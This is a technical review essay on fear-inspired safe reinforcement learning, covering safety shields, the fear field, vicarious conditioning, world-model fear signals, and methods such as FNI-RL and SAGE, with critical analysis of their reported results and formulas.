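Researchers disagree about whether to deduct reward when a shield blocks an agent's action. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) cites work that favours the deduction because the agent will need fewer interventions later, and other work that found it harmful. One possible problem is that if the shield blocks too much, the deduction would also teach the agent to avoid safe actions.

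### Where these methods stand now

*A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2024) describes a trade-off in robot navigation. An agent that learns to respect a limit can be safe by the end of training, but only after many collisions. Strictly blocking unsafe actions prevents the collisions but restricts exploration and lowers the reward.

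The strongest formal guarantees come from shields that engineers derive from an explicit model of the world. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that the symbolic methods behind these guarantees don't scale as well as learning does. A learned critic can work directly from camera images but offers no comparable proof.

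Methods with a fixed critic and recovery policy need a suitable dataset before learning begins, which limits where designers can use them, according to *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (2025). The paper's alternative scales down the agent's actions when it predicts a violation, instead of replacing them. This suits tasks where gentler movements are safer, such as steering close to a wall, but seems less suitable for emergencies that call for a strong action, such as hard braking.

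Other researchers have tried to make overrides less cautious. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several backup policies and trains an additional one to enlarge the region where the agent can safely explore. This addresses the problem Hans and colleagues saw in their turbine, where a weak backup limited what the agent could try.

Designers can also combine these methods. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety term to the agent's training and also filters its actions while it runs. The researchers report a better trade-off between return and safety than the comparison methods achieved. The combination makes sense because training can remove most of the dangerous choices and the filter can catch the rest. Most of these results come from developers evaluating their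 own methods on tests they chose, so the results don't establish one best design for every task.

### The fear field

A shield that relies on a model of the world can fail when the world changes. To address this, Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues designed the fear field, a margin around known hazards that widens when the shield's predictions are wrong.

The shield was tested in Frozen Lake, a grid world where a robot has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The test grid had 100 squares, 16 of them holes. The robot normally moved one square at a time, but two during a slippery period. The shield was given the holes' locations and used a small neural network to predict each move.

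Suppose the robot is two squares to the left of a hole and is about to move right. The shield predicts that it will stop on the square in between, so it allows the move, and the robot slides into the hole. The fear field's width is the distance between the predicted and the actual position. If an earlier slide had produced an error of one square, the field would cover every square next to a hole, and the shield would block the move. The robot therefore has to survive at least one wrong prediction before the field can protect it.

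The researchers ran 50 trials of 700 episodes, starting with 350 episodes of normal ice.

| Agent | Unsafe states reached |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.77192% |
| Q-learning with a shield | 0.0156% |
| Q-learning with a shield and a fear field | 0.00179% |

The shield alone made unsafe states about 50 times rarer, and adding the fear field made them about nine times rarer again. In 60% of the trials, the agent with the fear field never reached an unsafe state. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the retrained network still made wrong predictions.

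The extra caution slowed the agent after the ice changed. A one-square field around 16 holes can cover up to 64 of the 84 safe squares, so the agent often had to find a new route. In 2 of the 50 trials, it never learned a working policy after the ice returned to normal. It kept ending up in an unsafe state, so it could not collect the data it needed to correct its model. The shield stays cautious until the model has been right for 800 steps in a row, so a model that never improves can keep the field in place indefinitely.

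Odriozola Olalde, Zamalloa and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further in *Towards robust shielded reinforcement learning through adaptive constraints and exploration*. The abstract of Odriozola Olalde's doctoral thesis, in Mondragon Unibertsitatea's *The student Haritz Odriozola Olalde an EXCELLENT with mention DOCTORATE INTERNATIONAL* (2025), reports safety improvements of up to two orders of magnitude in simulated tasks where conditions changed, with performance the same or better. The original test had no randomness and the designers marked every hole in advance, so it shows little about how the method would handle unknown hazards.

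### Does the word "fear" add anything?

Calling a danger estimate "fear" may add nothing. If Lipton and colleagues had called their fear model's output "estimated probability of failure", their algorithm would work the same way. Hans and colleagues' safety function and Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic do similar jobs without being named after an emotion.

Calling the estimate a probability of failure also makes errors easier to find. If an estimator gives certain states a 30% probability of failure, an engineer can check whether about 30% of them lead to failure. Intrinsic fear's outputs are inflated, so the real figure could be about 1%. Someone who reads only that the agent's fear is 0.3 has no obvious reason to check. The term "probability of failure" also prompts an engineer to ask how soon the failure would happen and how the agent would act in the meantime.

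Researchers use "fear" for different quantities. Maggie's fear depended on the worst outcome it remembered, Broekens's later definition depends on anticipated disappointment, and the fear field's width depends on prediction error. Evidence that one of these quantities prevents accidents doesn't show that the others do.

An estimated probability of failure can leave out how reliable the model behind it is. When the ice became slippery, the shield's model predicted a safe landing just before the robot fell. The fear field helped because it responded to evidence that the model was unreliable. Hu and colleagues' fear signal likewise combines predicted harm with the model's uncertainty, so it would be wrong to call it a "probability of failure". According to the thesis abstract, "intelligent life forms" inspired the fear field. An animal that becomes more careful in unfamiliar surroundings is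 a natural example for this design to follow.

Engineers can reach similar designs without the analogy to fear. Kwon and colleagues' adaptive shield also handles hidden changes, such as changes in friction, but they describe it in terms of safety and dynamics. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues themselves cite an earlier drone controller that kept a fixed margin inside its safety limits and deployed a parachute if the drone crossed it. The fear field's main advance over that controller was to let the margin vary.

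The terms "estimated probability of failure" and "prediction error" are more useful than "fear" for specifying or assessing an agent, because engineers can measure the two quantities separately. "Fear" is more useful earlier, when a designer is looking for ideas about what should make an agent cautious.

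## Learning what to fear from others' examples

Intrinsic fear and Maggie's fear of Alvaro both start only after the agent has been harmed. A simulated agent can learn this way, but a real robot's first fall down a stairwell may destroy it. Rodney Sanchez and his colleagues at Rochester Institute of Technology try to instill fear beforehand by training the agent on short examples of someone approaching danger. Psychologists call learning from another's experience vicarious conditioning.

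### Death without a reward signal

In some environments, an agent can die many times and still learn nothing, because death doesn't change its reward. In a simulated task called Sidewalk, the agent sees the world in the first person and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It has to walk along a pavement to an object without stepping into the street. The Farama Foundation's *Sidewalk* page gives the reward for reaching the object as

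1 − 0.2 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

so success earns between 0.8 and 1. Stepping into the street ends the episode with a reward of 0. Running out of time also earns 0, according to the Farama Foundation's *Design and Customization* page. Until the agent first reaches the object, its reward is 0 whatever it does, and it has no reason to prefer the pavement to the street. Lava works the same way in MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds that *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes.

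Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied silent death mathematically. For an agent that maximizes reward, receiving no more rewards after death is equivalent to receiving 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if all other rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward can thus change an agent from one that avoids death to one that seeks it.

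They also proved that an idealized learning agent grows more confident that its world is safe each time it survives a risk, because it could only learn otherwise by dying. A simulated agent avoids this problem by starting a new episode after it dies. An agent with only one life needs another source of information about death, which others' examples could provide.

### How the memory network learns and warns

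*Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and Heard, 2024) trained a memory network on single images from an empty MiniGrid room, each labelled "avoid" or "other". The agent then moved to different MiniGrid tasks, where its penalty increased the more its current view resembled the "avoid" images.

A network that classified its training images well didn't always produce useful fear in other tasks. In a task with moving obstacles, networks with accuracies from 68% to 95% made the agent avoid danger, but one with 100% accuracy did not. In a task with several lava crossings, a network with 72% accuracy worked, but networks with 80% and 100% did not. Sanchez and colleagues think the most accurate networks had learned details specific to the empty room. But these were individual runs, and in one task a network with 54% accuracy also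 produced avoidance. If the two labels were equally common, that network was barely better than chance, so the agent may not have been responding to danger.

A single image also can't distinguish an agent walking towards the street from one that is merely near it. In the 2025 Sidewalk study, Sanchez and colleagues used sequences of three images instead. Their method works as follows:

1. The researchers place the agent somewhere safe and steer it towards the street within three actions. For safe examples, they start it at a random position and take three actions in any direction except towards the street. They record 38 examples of each kind.
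2. A neural network that reads images in order converts each sequence into a list of numbers, called an encoding, and writes it to memory.
3. The network learns to tell dangerous sequences from safe ones by comparing encodings. Its output, p, is its estimate of the probability that a sequence is dangerous.
4. The agent starts learning the task. After every step, the memory network rates the agent's latest images, and the agent receives a penalty if p is above a threshold.

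The group's 2026 paper writes the rule as

reward = task reward + α v p, if p > θ

reward = task reward, otherwise

where v is the value the teacher gives the example (negative for danger), α sets the strength of the signal, and θ is the threshold. Suppose α is 1, v is −1 and p is 0.7. The agent loses 0.7 if the threshold is 0.25 or 0.60, and nothing if it is 0.95. Since the network chooses between two classes, a threshold of 0.25 penalizes even some sequences that it rates as probably safe.

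The agent needs images from its own point of view, whereas an animal can learn by watching another animal from the outside. The agent doesn't need the teacher's actions, rewards or policy.

### Survival on the Sidewalk

The agents in the 2025 study learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes small updates to the policy based on recent experience. Each of five runs lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps. The last column shows the average penalty divided by the average episode length.

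| Agent | Mean episode length | Fear penalty per episode | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115 ± 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier single-image fear | 61 ± 19 | 29.6 | 0.49 |
| Sequence fear, threshold 0.25 | 129 ± 9 | 6.2 | 0.05 |
| Sequence fear, threshold 0.60 | 135 ± 11 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| Sequence fear, threshold 0.95 | 108 ± 7 | 9.5 | 0.09 |

At the low and middle thresholds, the agents survived longer than the agent without fear, but they almost never completed the task. The highest average task reward in any fear condition was 0.001, or about one success in 900 episodes. An earlier method that started from a known optimal policy averaged 0.769, so the task is solvable.

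Survival is also a weak measure in this environment. An agent that turned left on every step would survive all 150 steps, longer than any trained agent did. The study therefore shows that a few examples can teach an agent to avoid the street, but it doesn't show that the examples help the agent do anything else.

### Why a constant penalty favours early death

The single-image agent died about twice as fast as the agent with no fear. Its memory network penalized every image to some extent, by an average of 0.49 per step. At that rate, the penalty for surviving 150 steps is about 73, while the reward for reaching the object is at most 1. Walking into the street after ten steps limits the penalty to about 5. Sanchez and colleagues compare the penalty to a living cost. The agent does best by ending the episode quickly, as it does on Cart-Pole when the fear radius is too wide.

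Even a small penalty on safe states can make dying the better choice. Suppose the street is three steps away and each step toward it carries a penalty of 1, so the total penalty for dying is 3. If 100 steps remain and each safe step carries a penalty of c, the total for surviving is 100c. Without discounting, dying is better once c exceeds 0.03. A threshold prevents this by removing the penalty from every state where p is low, provided the network gives safe states a low p.

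Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward from an expert's behaviour. Common algorithms implicitly assign a reward of 0 to everything after an episode ends, so the agent tries to finish early if the learned reward is always negative, and may go round in circles to avoid finishing if it is always positive.

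*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured this in several grid worlds. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with several possible endings, they produced shorter episodes and fewer successes.

Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that ending could itself be good or bad. A designer could instead add a penalty for dying, as intrinsic fear does. If an agent loses 0.49 on every step and its discount factor is 0.99, living forever gives a total discounted loss of 0.49 / (1 − 0.99) = 49, so a death penalty above 49 would remove the incentive to die early. The agent has to know that it died, which it can recognize from the end of the episode even when the reward is 0, as long as it can distinguish death from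 success and from running out of time.

*DERAIL* (2020) offers a simple test for bias towards ending episodes. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An agent with this bias does well in the second version and badly in the first.

### The comparison with anxiety disorders

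People with generalized anxiety disorder worry persistently and excessively. Sanchez and colleagues cite research suggesting that they encode irrelevant features of a threat and so feel constantly at risk. They argue that a low threshold affects their agent similarly, since even a slight resemblance to the examples brings a penalty. They therefore expected the agent with the lowest threshold to survive longest and reach the object least often.

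The results match neither prediction. The middle-threshold agent survived longest, at 135 steps, compared with 129 for the low-threshold agent, but with only five runs that gap could easily be due to chance. The low-threshold agent reached the object more consistently than the middle-threshold agent, which reached it only in a few episodes of one run.

The analogy to anxiety fits the mechanism, because a lower threshold makes the agent treat more situations as dangerous. But anxiety is a disorder partly because it stops people from doing things they could otherwise do. The agent without fear never reached the object, so this experiment couldn't show fear stopping the agent from doing something it could otherwise do.

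### The 2026 Sidewalk results

In *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026) repeated the Sidewalk test with 26 examples per class and measured only the last 200 of 1,000 episodes. They also trained some agents on the fear signal alone, without the task reward. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for four of the conditions below, and the others are calculated from its reported spreads with the same formula.

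| Agent | Mean episode length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 116.9 | 111.7 to 122.1 |
| Single-image fear | 44.3 | 8.7 to 80.0 |
| Fear only, threshold 0.25 | 130.6 | 113.8 to 147.4 |
| Fear only, threshold 0.60 | 140.0 | 126.1 to 153.8 |
| Fear only, threshold 0.95 | 100.2 | 37.8 to 162.6 |
| Fear and task reward, threshold 0.25 | 126.4 | 107.9 to 144.8 |
| Fear and task reward, threshold 0.60 | 142.2 | 132.6 to 151.8 |
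| Fear and task reward, threshold 0.95 | 133.8 | 118.3 to 149.3 |

Some intervals extend beyond 150 steps, the longest possible episode, so they are only approximate. The improvement at 0.60 is still convincing because it appears with and without the task reward and agrees with the 2025 study. At 0.25, the agent with both rewards wasn't reliably better than the one without fear. The average task reward again stayed near zero in every condition, and including the task reward made no significant difference to survival.

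The two papers explain the low threshold in opposite ways. The 2025 paper describes it as penalizing anything that resembles danger, while the 2026 paper suggests that it activates too rarely to shape behaviour. The formula supports the 2025 explanation, because for the same network and sequence of images, a threshold of 0.25 activates whenever a threshold of 0.95 does, and at other times too.

With a threshold of 0.95 and no task reward, one or two of the five runs failed badly. The average penalty in this condition started at about 60 to 95 per episode. The memory network in the failed runs may have rated everything as almost certainly dangerous. A high threshold can't filter out such mistakes, and the agent would again do best by dying early.

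### Learning what to approach

The 2026 paper also tested conditioning in CarRacing, a driving game viewed from above. The agent earned its task reward by covering sections of the track. The researchers restricted the car's field of view and ended the episode, without a penalty, when the car touched the grass. Examples of driving in the centre of the lane had a positive value, and examples of driving off the road had a negative one.

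| Agent | Threshold | Mean episode length (95% interval) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | None | 33.3 (30.3 to 36.2) | 4.66 |
| Single-image fear | None | 24.4 (16.0 to 32.8) | 2.93 |
| Positive examples | 0.20 | 81.3 (51.8 to 110.9) | 1.65 |
| Positive examples | 0.60 | 83.2 (65.6 to 100.8) | 2.05 |
| Positive examples | 0.90 | 88.5 (81.9 to 95.0) | 1.36 |
| Negative examples | 0.20 | 24.3 (17.2 to 31.4) | 2.53 |
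| Negative examples | 0.60 | 18.4 (16.2 to 20.6) | 1.92 |
| Negative examples | 0.90 | 24.8 (18.9 to 30.6) | 2.83 |
| Both | 0.20 | 78.7 (42.0 to 115.4) | 1.09 |
| Both | 0.60 | 57.5 (16.6 to 98.3) | 1.82 |
| Both | 0.90 | 61.8 (16.8 to 106.8) | 1.51 |

With positive examples, the car survived nearly three times as long as with PPO alone, but it earned less than half the task reward. At a threshold of 0.90, its reward per step was about a ninth as high. Sanchez and colleagues attribute this to the longer path along the centre of the lane. But a centre line isn't nine times as long as a racing line, so the car was probably also driving slowly. It received about 0.53 per step for resembling the examples, which encouraged it to stay in the centre for as long as possible instead of making progress. The paper also mentions that the game deducts a penalty for each step, which would have reduced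 a slower car's total.

The content of the examples may therefore explain little of the longer survival. Any positive reward on most steps gives an agent an incentive to stay alive, as Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out for imitation learning. A useful comparison would have been a car that received a constant bonus of 0.53 per step and no examples.

Negative examples made the car crash sooner. The researchers conclude that avoidance conditioning doesn't suit tasks that require the agent to approach something. But this car had to avoid the grass to survive, which the negative examples were supposed to teach. The edge of the track is often in view, so the memory network may have matched almost every view to danger. At a threshold of 0.60, the car lost about 0.30 per step, so a shorter episode would have limited its total loss.

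### Predicting a driver's bodily stress

A teacher can also provide warnings without labelling anything. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used the bodily reactions of four experienced drivers as each steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes. A sensor on one finger measured their pulse, which weakens there when a person is frightened or anxious because the body diverts blood from the extremities. In one recording, the pulse began to weaken before the driver hit a wall.

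The researchers trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse, from 0 to 1, from the view through the windscreen. A high value meant that a driver would probably be calm. The learning car then received

reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse strength

where w is the weight on the task. The researchers tried three tasks (driving fast, travelling far from the start and reaching a goal) and averaged the results over ten runs. Every collision ended the episode with a reward of −10, so death wasn't silent here.

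On all three tasks, agents learned faster with a suitable mixture of the two rewards than with the task reward alone. Weights around 0.25 worked best. With much lower weights, the car stayed safe by barely moving, another case of over-avoidance. In another test, the predicted pulse supplied the whole reward in the first episode, half in the second and a tenth in the tenth. Episodes lasted longer with this schedule than with a fixed weight of 0.25.

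The predicted pulse is never negative, so it also rewards the car just for surviving. McDuff and Kapoor compared it with a reward based on the distance to the nearest wall, which is never negative either. The car with the pulse reward drove faster and survived longer, which suggests that the network had learned more than how to keep away from walls. It may also have learned, for example, not to turn sharply at high speed.

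It is less clear how well the network predicted the pulse. The main results use the first driver's model, which had the largest error of the four, 0.189. Random guessing had an error of 0.339. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always predicted 0.5 would have had an error of about 0.18, slightly lower than the network's. The researchers report similar results with the other drivers' more accurate models.

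### When the teacher is wrong

A driver who hasn't noticed a hazard stays calm, and a network trained on that driver's pulse will rate the hazard as safe. Excitement can make a harmless situation look dangerous. Someone who labels examples by hand can make both mistakes too.

The 2026 method multiplies the teacher's value by a trust factor between 0 and 1, but Sanchez and colleagues fixed this factor at 1, as if the agent were a young child learning from a parent. They argue that the task reward will eventually override bad advice if the largest task reward exceeds the largest penalty. This condition isn't sufficient, because the agent can receive the penalty on many steps but the reward for success only once.

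Suppose a teacher wrongly marks a stretch of pavement as dangerous, and every route to the object crosses it. If crossing takes three steps at a penalty of 0.45 each, the agent loses 1.35 to earn at most 1, so it does better by staying where it is, even though each penalty is smaller than the reward. Halving the trust factor would reduce the total penalty to about 0.68 and make the trip worthwhile, but it would also halve the penalty for walking towards the street.

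If the teacher leaves out a danger, the agent can learn about it only from its own experience. With a silent death, that experience may teach it nothing. The Sidewalk agent without fear, for example, was still walking into the street after hundreds of episodes.

Biased examples could also make a robot afraid of people. Sanchez and colleagues warn that an unbalanced set of examples could make the agent's behaviour prejudiced against a group. The robot could then avoid people who had never harmed anyone.

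The memory network can't correct any of these errors later, because the researchers freeze it before the agent starts learning. A feared state keeps its penalty however often the agent visits it without harm. A designer could let the network keep learning from safe visits, but an agent rarely visits a state it has learned to avoid. Someone would have to make the agent visit the state under supervision or in a simulator, and lower the penalty if nothing bad happened.

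## Predicting danger with a learned world model

The Sidewalk agent needed a teacher because it couldn't learn about the street without dying there. An agent with a world model can instead try an action in the model first and fear the predicted outcome. Broekens used this idea to define fear in his later theory, and several research groups have since used it to control vehicles.

### From an imagined future to a fear signal

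Suppose a self-driving car is evaluating a lane change. Its world model takes the current state and the lane change as input and predicts the next state and the probability of a collision. The car's policy then chooses an action for the predicted state, and the model predicts again from there. Repeating this a few times produces an imagined trajectory with a collision probability at each step.

The designer has to turn those probabilities into one number. If they are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50, their average is about 0.21. If each is conditional on no earlier collision, the probability of a collision at some point is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 0.56. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore allow the lane change if applied to the average but block it if applied to the overall probability.

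The model learns what precedes a collision from recorded transitions, so it can predict a crash at a junction the car has never visited only if that junction resembles places where something went wrong before. The model can also lose what it has learned, as the four-legged robot's fall predictor could. Errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one. The driving systems therefore predict only a short way ahead and add the model's uncertainty to the harm it predicts.

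### A driver and an adversary

*Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents FNI-RL, an agent modelled on the amygdala, a part of the brain that triggers defensive responses to threats. The agent's fear combines anticipated harm with uncertainty, according to a summary by NTU (2024), the Singapore university where the team developed the agent.

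Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, describe FNI-RL as a contest between two agents. A protagonist drives, and an adversary tries to make the drive more dangerous. In simplified form:

protagonist: maximize return, while keeping total fear below a limit

adversary: maximize total fear

At every step, FNI-RL combines the two agents' action probabilities and selects an action from the result. Suppose that, when close behind another car, the protagonist would accelerate 5% of the time and the adversary 95%. If the adversary had a weight of one fifth, the car would accelerate 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23% of the time. Even after learning to avoid dangerous gaps, the protagonist would then experience them far more often than if it drove alone, which may reduce forgetting.

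He and colleagues compared the agent with other learning agents and 30 certified human drivers. They report that it did better than the other agents and about as well as the people across a range of dangerous situations. According to NTU's summary, it was better than people at avoiding a collision when a vehicle suddenly cut into its lane. Fast reactions help in that situation, so a computer would have an advantage even if it judged danger no better than a person.

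### Adding curiosity

In *"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained ground vehicles with both fear and curiosity, since too much fear stops an agent from exploring and too much curiosity leads it into places that damage it. Their method restricts the policy where it detects a potential hazard but encourages the vehicle to explore unknown areas.

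The method also uses the two signals to adjust how often training replays each stored transition, based on how threatening and how unfamiliar it is. This could help when a replay buffer contains few crashes. If ten crashes remain among a million transitions, giving each crash 1,000 times the usual weight would put one in about every third batch of 32, instead of one batch in 3,125. However, replaying catastrophes more often didn't help Lipton and colleagues' DQN, so changing the replay frequency may not be enough.

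The researchers tested the method in simulation and on real vehicles, and they report faster learning, better final performance and higher success rates. Because fear and curiosity both shape the restriction and the replay, a comparison with an ordinary agent can't isolate fear's contribution.

### SAGE's fear and its adjustable limit

Dong Hu and Chao Huang, who both worked on Feariosity, used curiosity differently in SAGE (self-aware guided exploration). SAGE uses a single fear signal as a penalty, a limit on average danger and an override. Hu and colleagues use "self-aware" to mean only that the agent estimates how risky and unfamiliar its situation is.

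SAGE's world model is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each make their own prediction from the same state and action. SAGE averages their predictions and calculates

F = βc + (1 − β)σ

where c is the predicted safety cost, usually the probability of a violation such as a collision, σ is the predicted uncertainty, and β sets the balance between them. With β at 0.7, a predicted cost of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5, fear is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29.

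Whether that is too much depends on curiosity, which SAGE defines as the distance between the state the model predicted and the state that actually followed. The limit on fear is

τ = τ_max − ρ (τ_max − τ_min)

where ρ is recent curiosity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the limit can vary between 0.2 and 0.6. If ρ is 0.8, the limit is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.28, so a fear of 0.29 exceeds it and an expert takes over. If ρ is 0.2, the limit is 0.52 and the agent continues. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy.

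SAGE uses curiosity to make the agent ask for help sooner, whereas curiosity usually rewards an agent for going somewhere new. This makes sense because a low fear estimate is less reliable when the model has just predicted other things wrongly.

Unlike fear, which is based on predictions, curiosity can lag behind events because the agent can measure a prediction error only after it has acted. SAGE also smooths the errors with a moving average, which adds to the delay. Suppose the smoothed error is 0.2 when the car enters an unfamiliar junction, and every new error is 1 and has a weight of 0.1. The limit then takes 13 steps to fall below 0.29, or 1.3 seconds at ten decisions per second. The fear field can lag in the same way.

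The printed equations also don't make clear how far ahead SAGE looks. Hu and colleagues define fear over several imagined steps, but their rule for takeovers refers to the one-step version. Taken literally, that rule would have the agent look only a tenth of a second ahead, since it makes ten decisions per second. The cost can still give earlier warning if it starts to rise before a collision. In tests on a physical robot, the cost was 0 when the nearest obstacle was at least 1 metre away and rose to 1 at half a metre.

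### Learning from takeovers and imagined states

Once the expert takes over, it keeps control for a short time so that the vehicle doesn't switch back and forth. SAGE records what the expert did and what the agent would have done, then trains the agent to imitate the expert with a weight of

exp [ Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, agent's action) ]

The weight is about 2.7 when SAGE's Q-value for the expert's action is 1 higher than for the agent's, and about 0.37 when it is 1 lower. The agent can therefore improve on an overcautious expert, but the weights depend on its own Q-values, which may be poor in the unfamiliar situations where it needs help.

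SAGE also stores imagined states in a separate buffer and uses both real and imagined states to train the policy towards high value and low fear. This can make the agent less likely to choose a dangerous action even if that action has not yet caused harm.

SAGE assigns a large negative value, −c*, to any transition that violates safety. Hu and colleagues give a formula for c* that should make every safe future better than an unsafe one. The formula adds a fear term to the rule from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step horizon and a fear multiplier λ of 2, c* is about 24.7.

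However, the derivation subtracts fear only once per trajectory, while the learning rule subtracts it at every step. If a safe road earns no reward and has a constant fear of 0.2, its value under the learning rule is −0.99 × 2 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.99), or −39.6. A crash would then look better than driving on, which is the same incentive to die early that the single-image agent had on the Sidewalk. The multiplier changes during training, so this may not happen in practice, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

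### What SAGE's uncertainty measures

Each network in SAGE's ensemble predicts an average outcome and a spread around it, and σ is the mean of those spreads. Hu and colleagues intend σ to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, but it doesn't measure how far the networks disagree with each other.

Suppose five networks predict how far ahead another car will be a moment from now. At an unfamiliar junction, they predict 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres, each with a spread of 0.5. SAGE's σ, before rescaling, is 0.5, even though the predictions have a standard deviation of about 2.8. On a familiar road where drivers behave erratically, all five networks predict 6 metres with a spread of 3. Here σ is 3 even though the predictions are identical, so SAGE's fear signal would be stronger on the familiar road.

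Fear of erratic drivers is reasonable, because an unpredictable car is dangerous even to someone who knows the road well. But the networks learn their spreads from familiar data, and that training doesn't require the spreads to widen in a new place. To make fear respond to ignorance, a designer could add the variance of the networks' average predictions to the mean of their squared spreads. This gives 8 + 0.25 = 8.25 at the junction and 0 + 9 = 9 on the erratic road, so both situations would cause similar fear.

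Curiosity partly fills the gap, since it reacts to actual prediction errors, but only after they occur.

### SAGE in simulation and on logged traffic

In one simulation, the car trained for 1,000 episodes on a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway merge, then for 500 more on another route with unfamiliar vehicles such as fire engines and ambulances. After the switch, SAGE's success rate fell less than those of FNI-RL and an ordinary learning agent, and it recovered faster. SAGE's fear and the number of takeovers rose at the switch, and takeovers later declined.

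The comparison favoured SAGE, even though it drove without its expert during evaluation. For the second route, SAGE had learned from the actions of an expert policy already trained on that route, while the other two agents had no such help.

Another simulation hid a pedestrian behind a parked truck, where the car's laser scanner couldn't detect them until they stepped out. A world model can still learn that driving quickly past such a truck often precedes a collision, so fear could rise while the pedestrian is out of sight. The ordinary agent kept colliding even after long training, while SAGE gradually widened its margin. SAGE's expert had learned from human demonstrations and corrections, so this test doesn't separate the benefit of fear from that of good instruction either.

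For a more realistic test, Hu and colleagues took 500 short traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded driving, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. In the normal version, the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In the adversarial version, the researchers changed those movements to create dangerous encounters such as sudden cut-ins. SAC and TD3 are standard learning algorithms without a fear signal. The table gives results on the test scenes, averaged over five runs.

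| Agent | Success, normal | Collisions, normal | Success, adversarial | Collisions, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| TD3 | 73.4% | 20.6% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% |

SAGE had fewer than half as many collisions as FNI-RL in the adversarial scenes, and it drove only about 5% more slowly than SAC. It still collided in roughly one scene in eight. The scenes came from real roads, but the driving was simulated. In the normal scenes, the recorded vehicles couldn't react to the agent, so a collision might occur where a real driver would have braked.

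### SAGE on a physical robot

Hu and colleagues also tested SAGE on a small wheeled robot indoors, at average speeds of about 0.35 to 0.46 metres per second. They ran each method 20 times on each of four tasks. HG-DAgger and Multi-Hug RL learn from human guidance, TEB is a conventional path planner, and the two diffusion methods learn from recorded data.

| Method | Narrow gap | Barrier | Crossing obstacle | Cut-in | Total out of 80 |
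|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| HG-DAgger | 20 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 70 |
| Multi-Hug RL | 20 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 67 |
| TEB | 20 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 58 |
| Diffusion-QL | 16 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 48 |
| SAC | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 47 |
| TD3 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 40 |
| Diffusion-BC | 14 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 33 |

With no failures in 80 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level. The test also didn't include FNI-RL, so it doesn't show whether SAGE's kind of fear works better than FNI-RL's on a real vehicle.

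The comparison with HG-DAgger is the most informative, because both methods learned from an expert. SAGE reached the goal ten more times than HG-DAgger did, all on the three harder tasks. But Hu and colleagues don't say whether SAGE's expert could still take over during the 80 attempts. If so, some of those successes were due to the expert.

In the task with a crossing obstacle, the researchers also followed the robot over nine rounds of driving and retraining. The expert usually stopped abruptly when the obstacle crossed its path. The robot eventually learned to pass behind it instead, so it did more than copy the expert's caution.

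### Brain-SAD's two policies

Brain-SAD, by Rong and colleagues, calculates fear in almost the same way as SAGE:

fear(s, a) = β × collision risk + (1 − β) × state uncertainty

The method uses an ensemble of networks to predict several steps ahead, and combines collision risk and uncertainty over those steps. Its uncertainty is again an average of the networks' predicted spreads, so it also misses disagreement between them. The text describes the collision risk as an average over the predicted steps, but the printed formula adds the steps up without dividing by their number. An implementation needs to include the division, because a later equation uses 1 − fear as a measure of calm, which would be negative if fear exceeded 1.

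Fear then helps to choose between a regular driving policy and an emergency policy. Brain-SAD keeps running levels of nervousness and calm, named after the brain chemicals norepinephrine and serotonin. In simplified form:

nervousness ← a × nervousness + b × fear

calm ← a × calm + b × (1 − fear)

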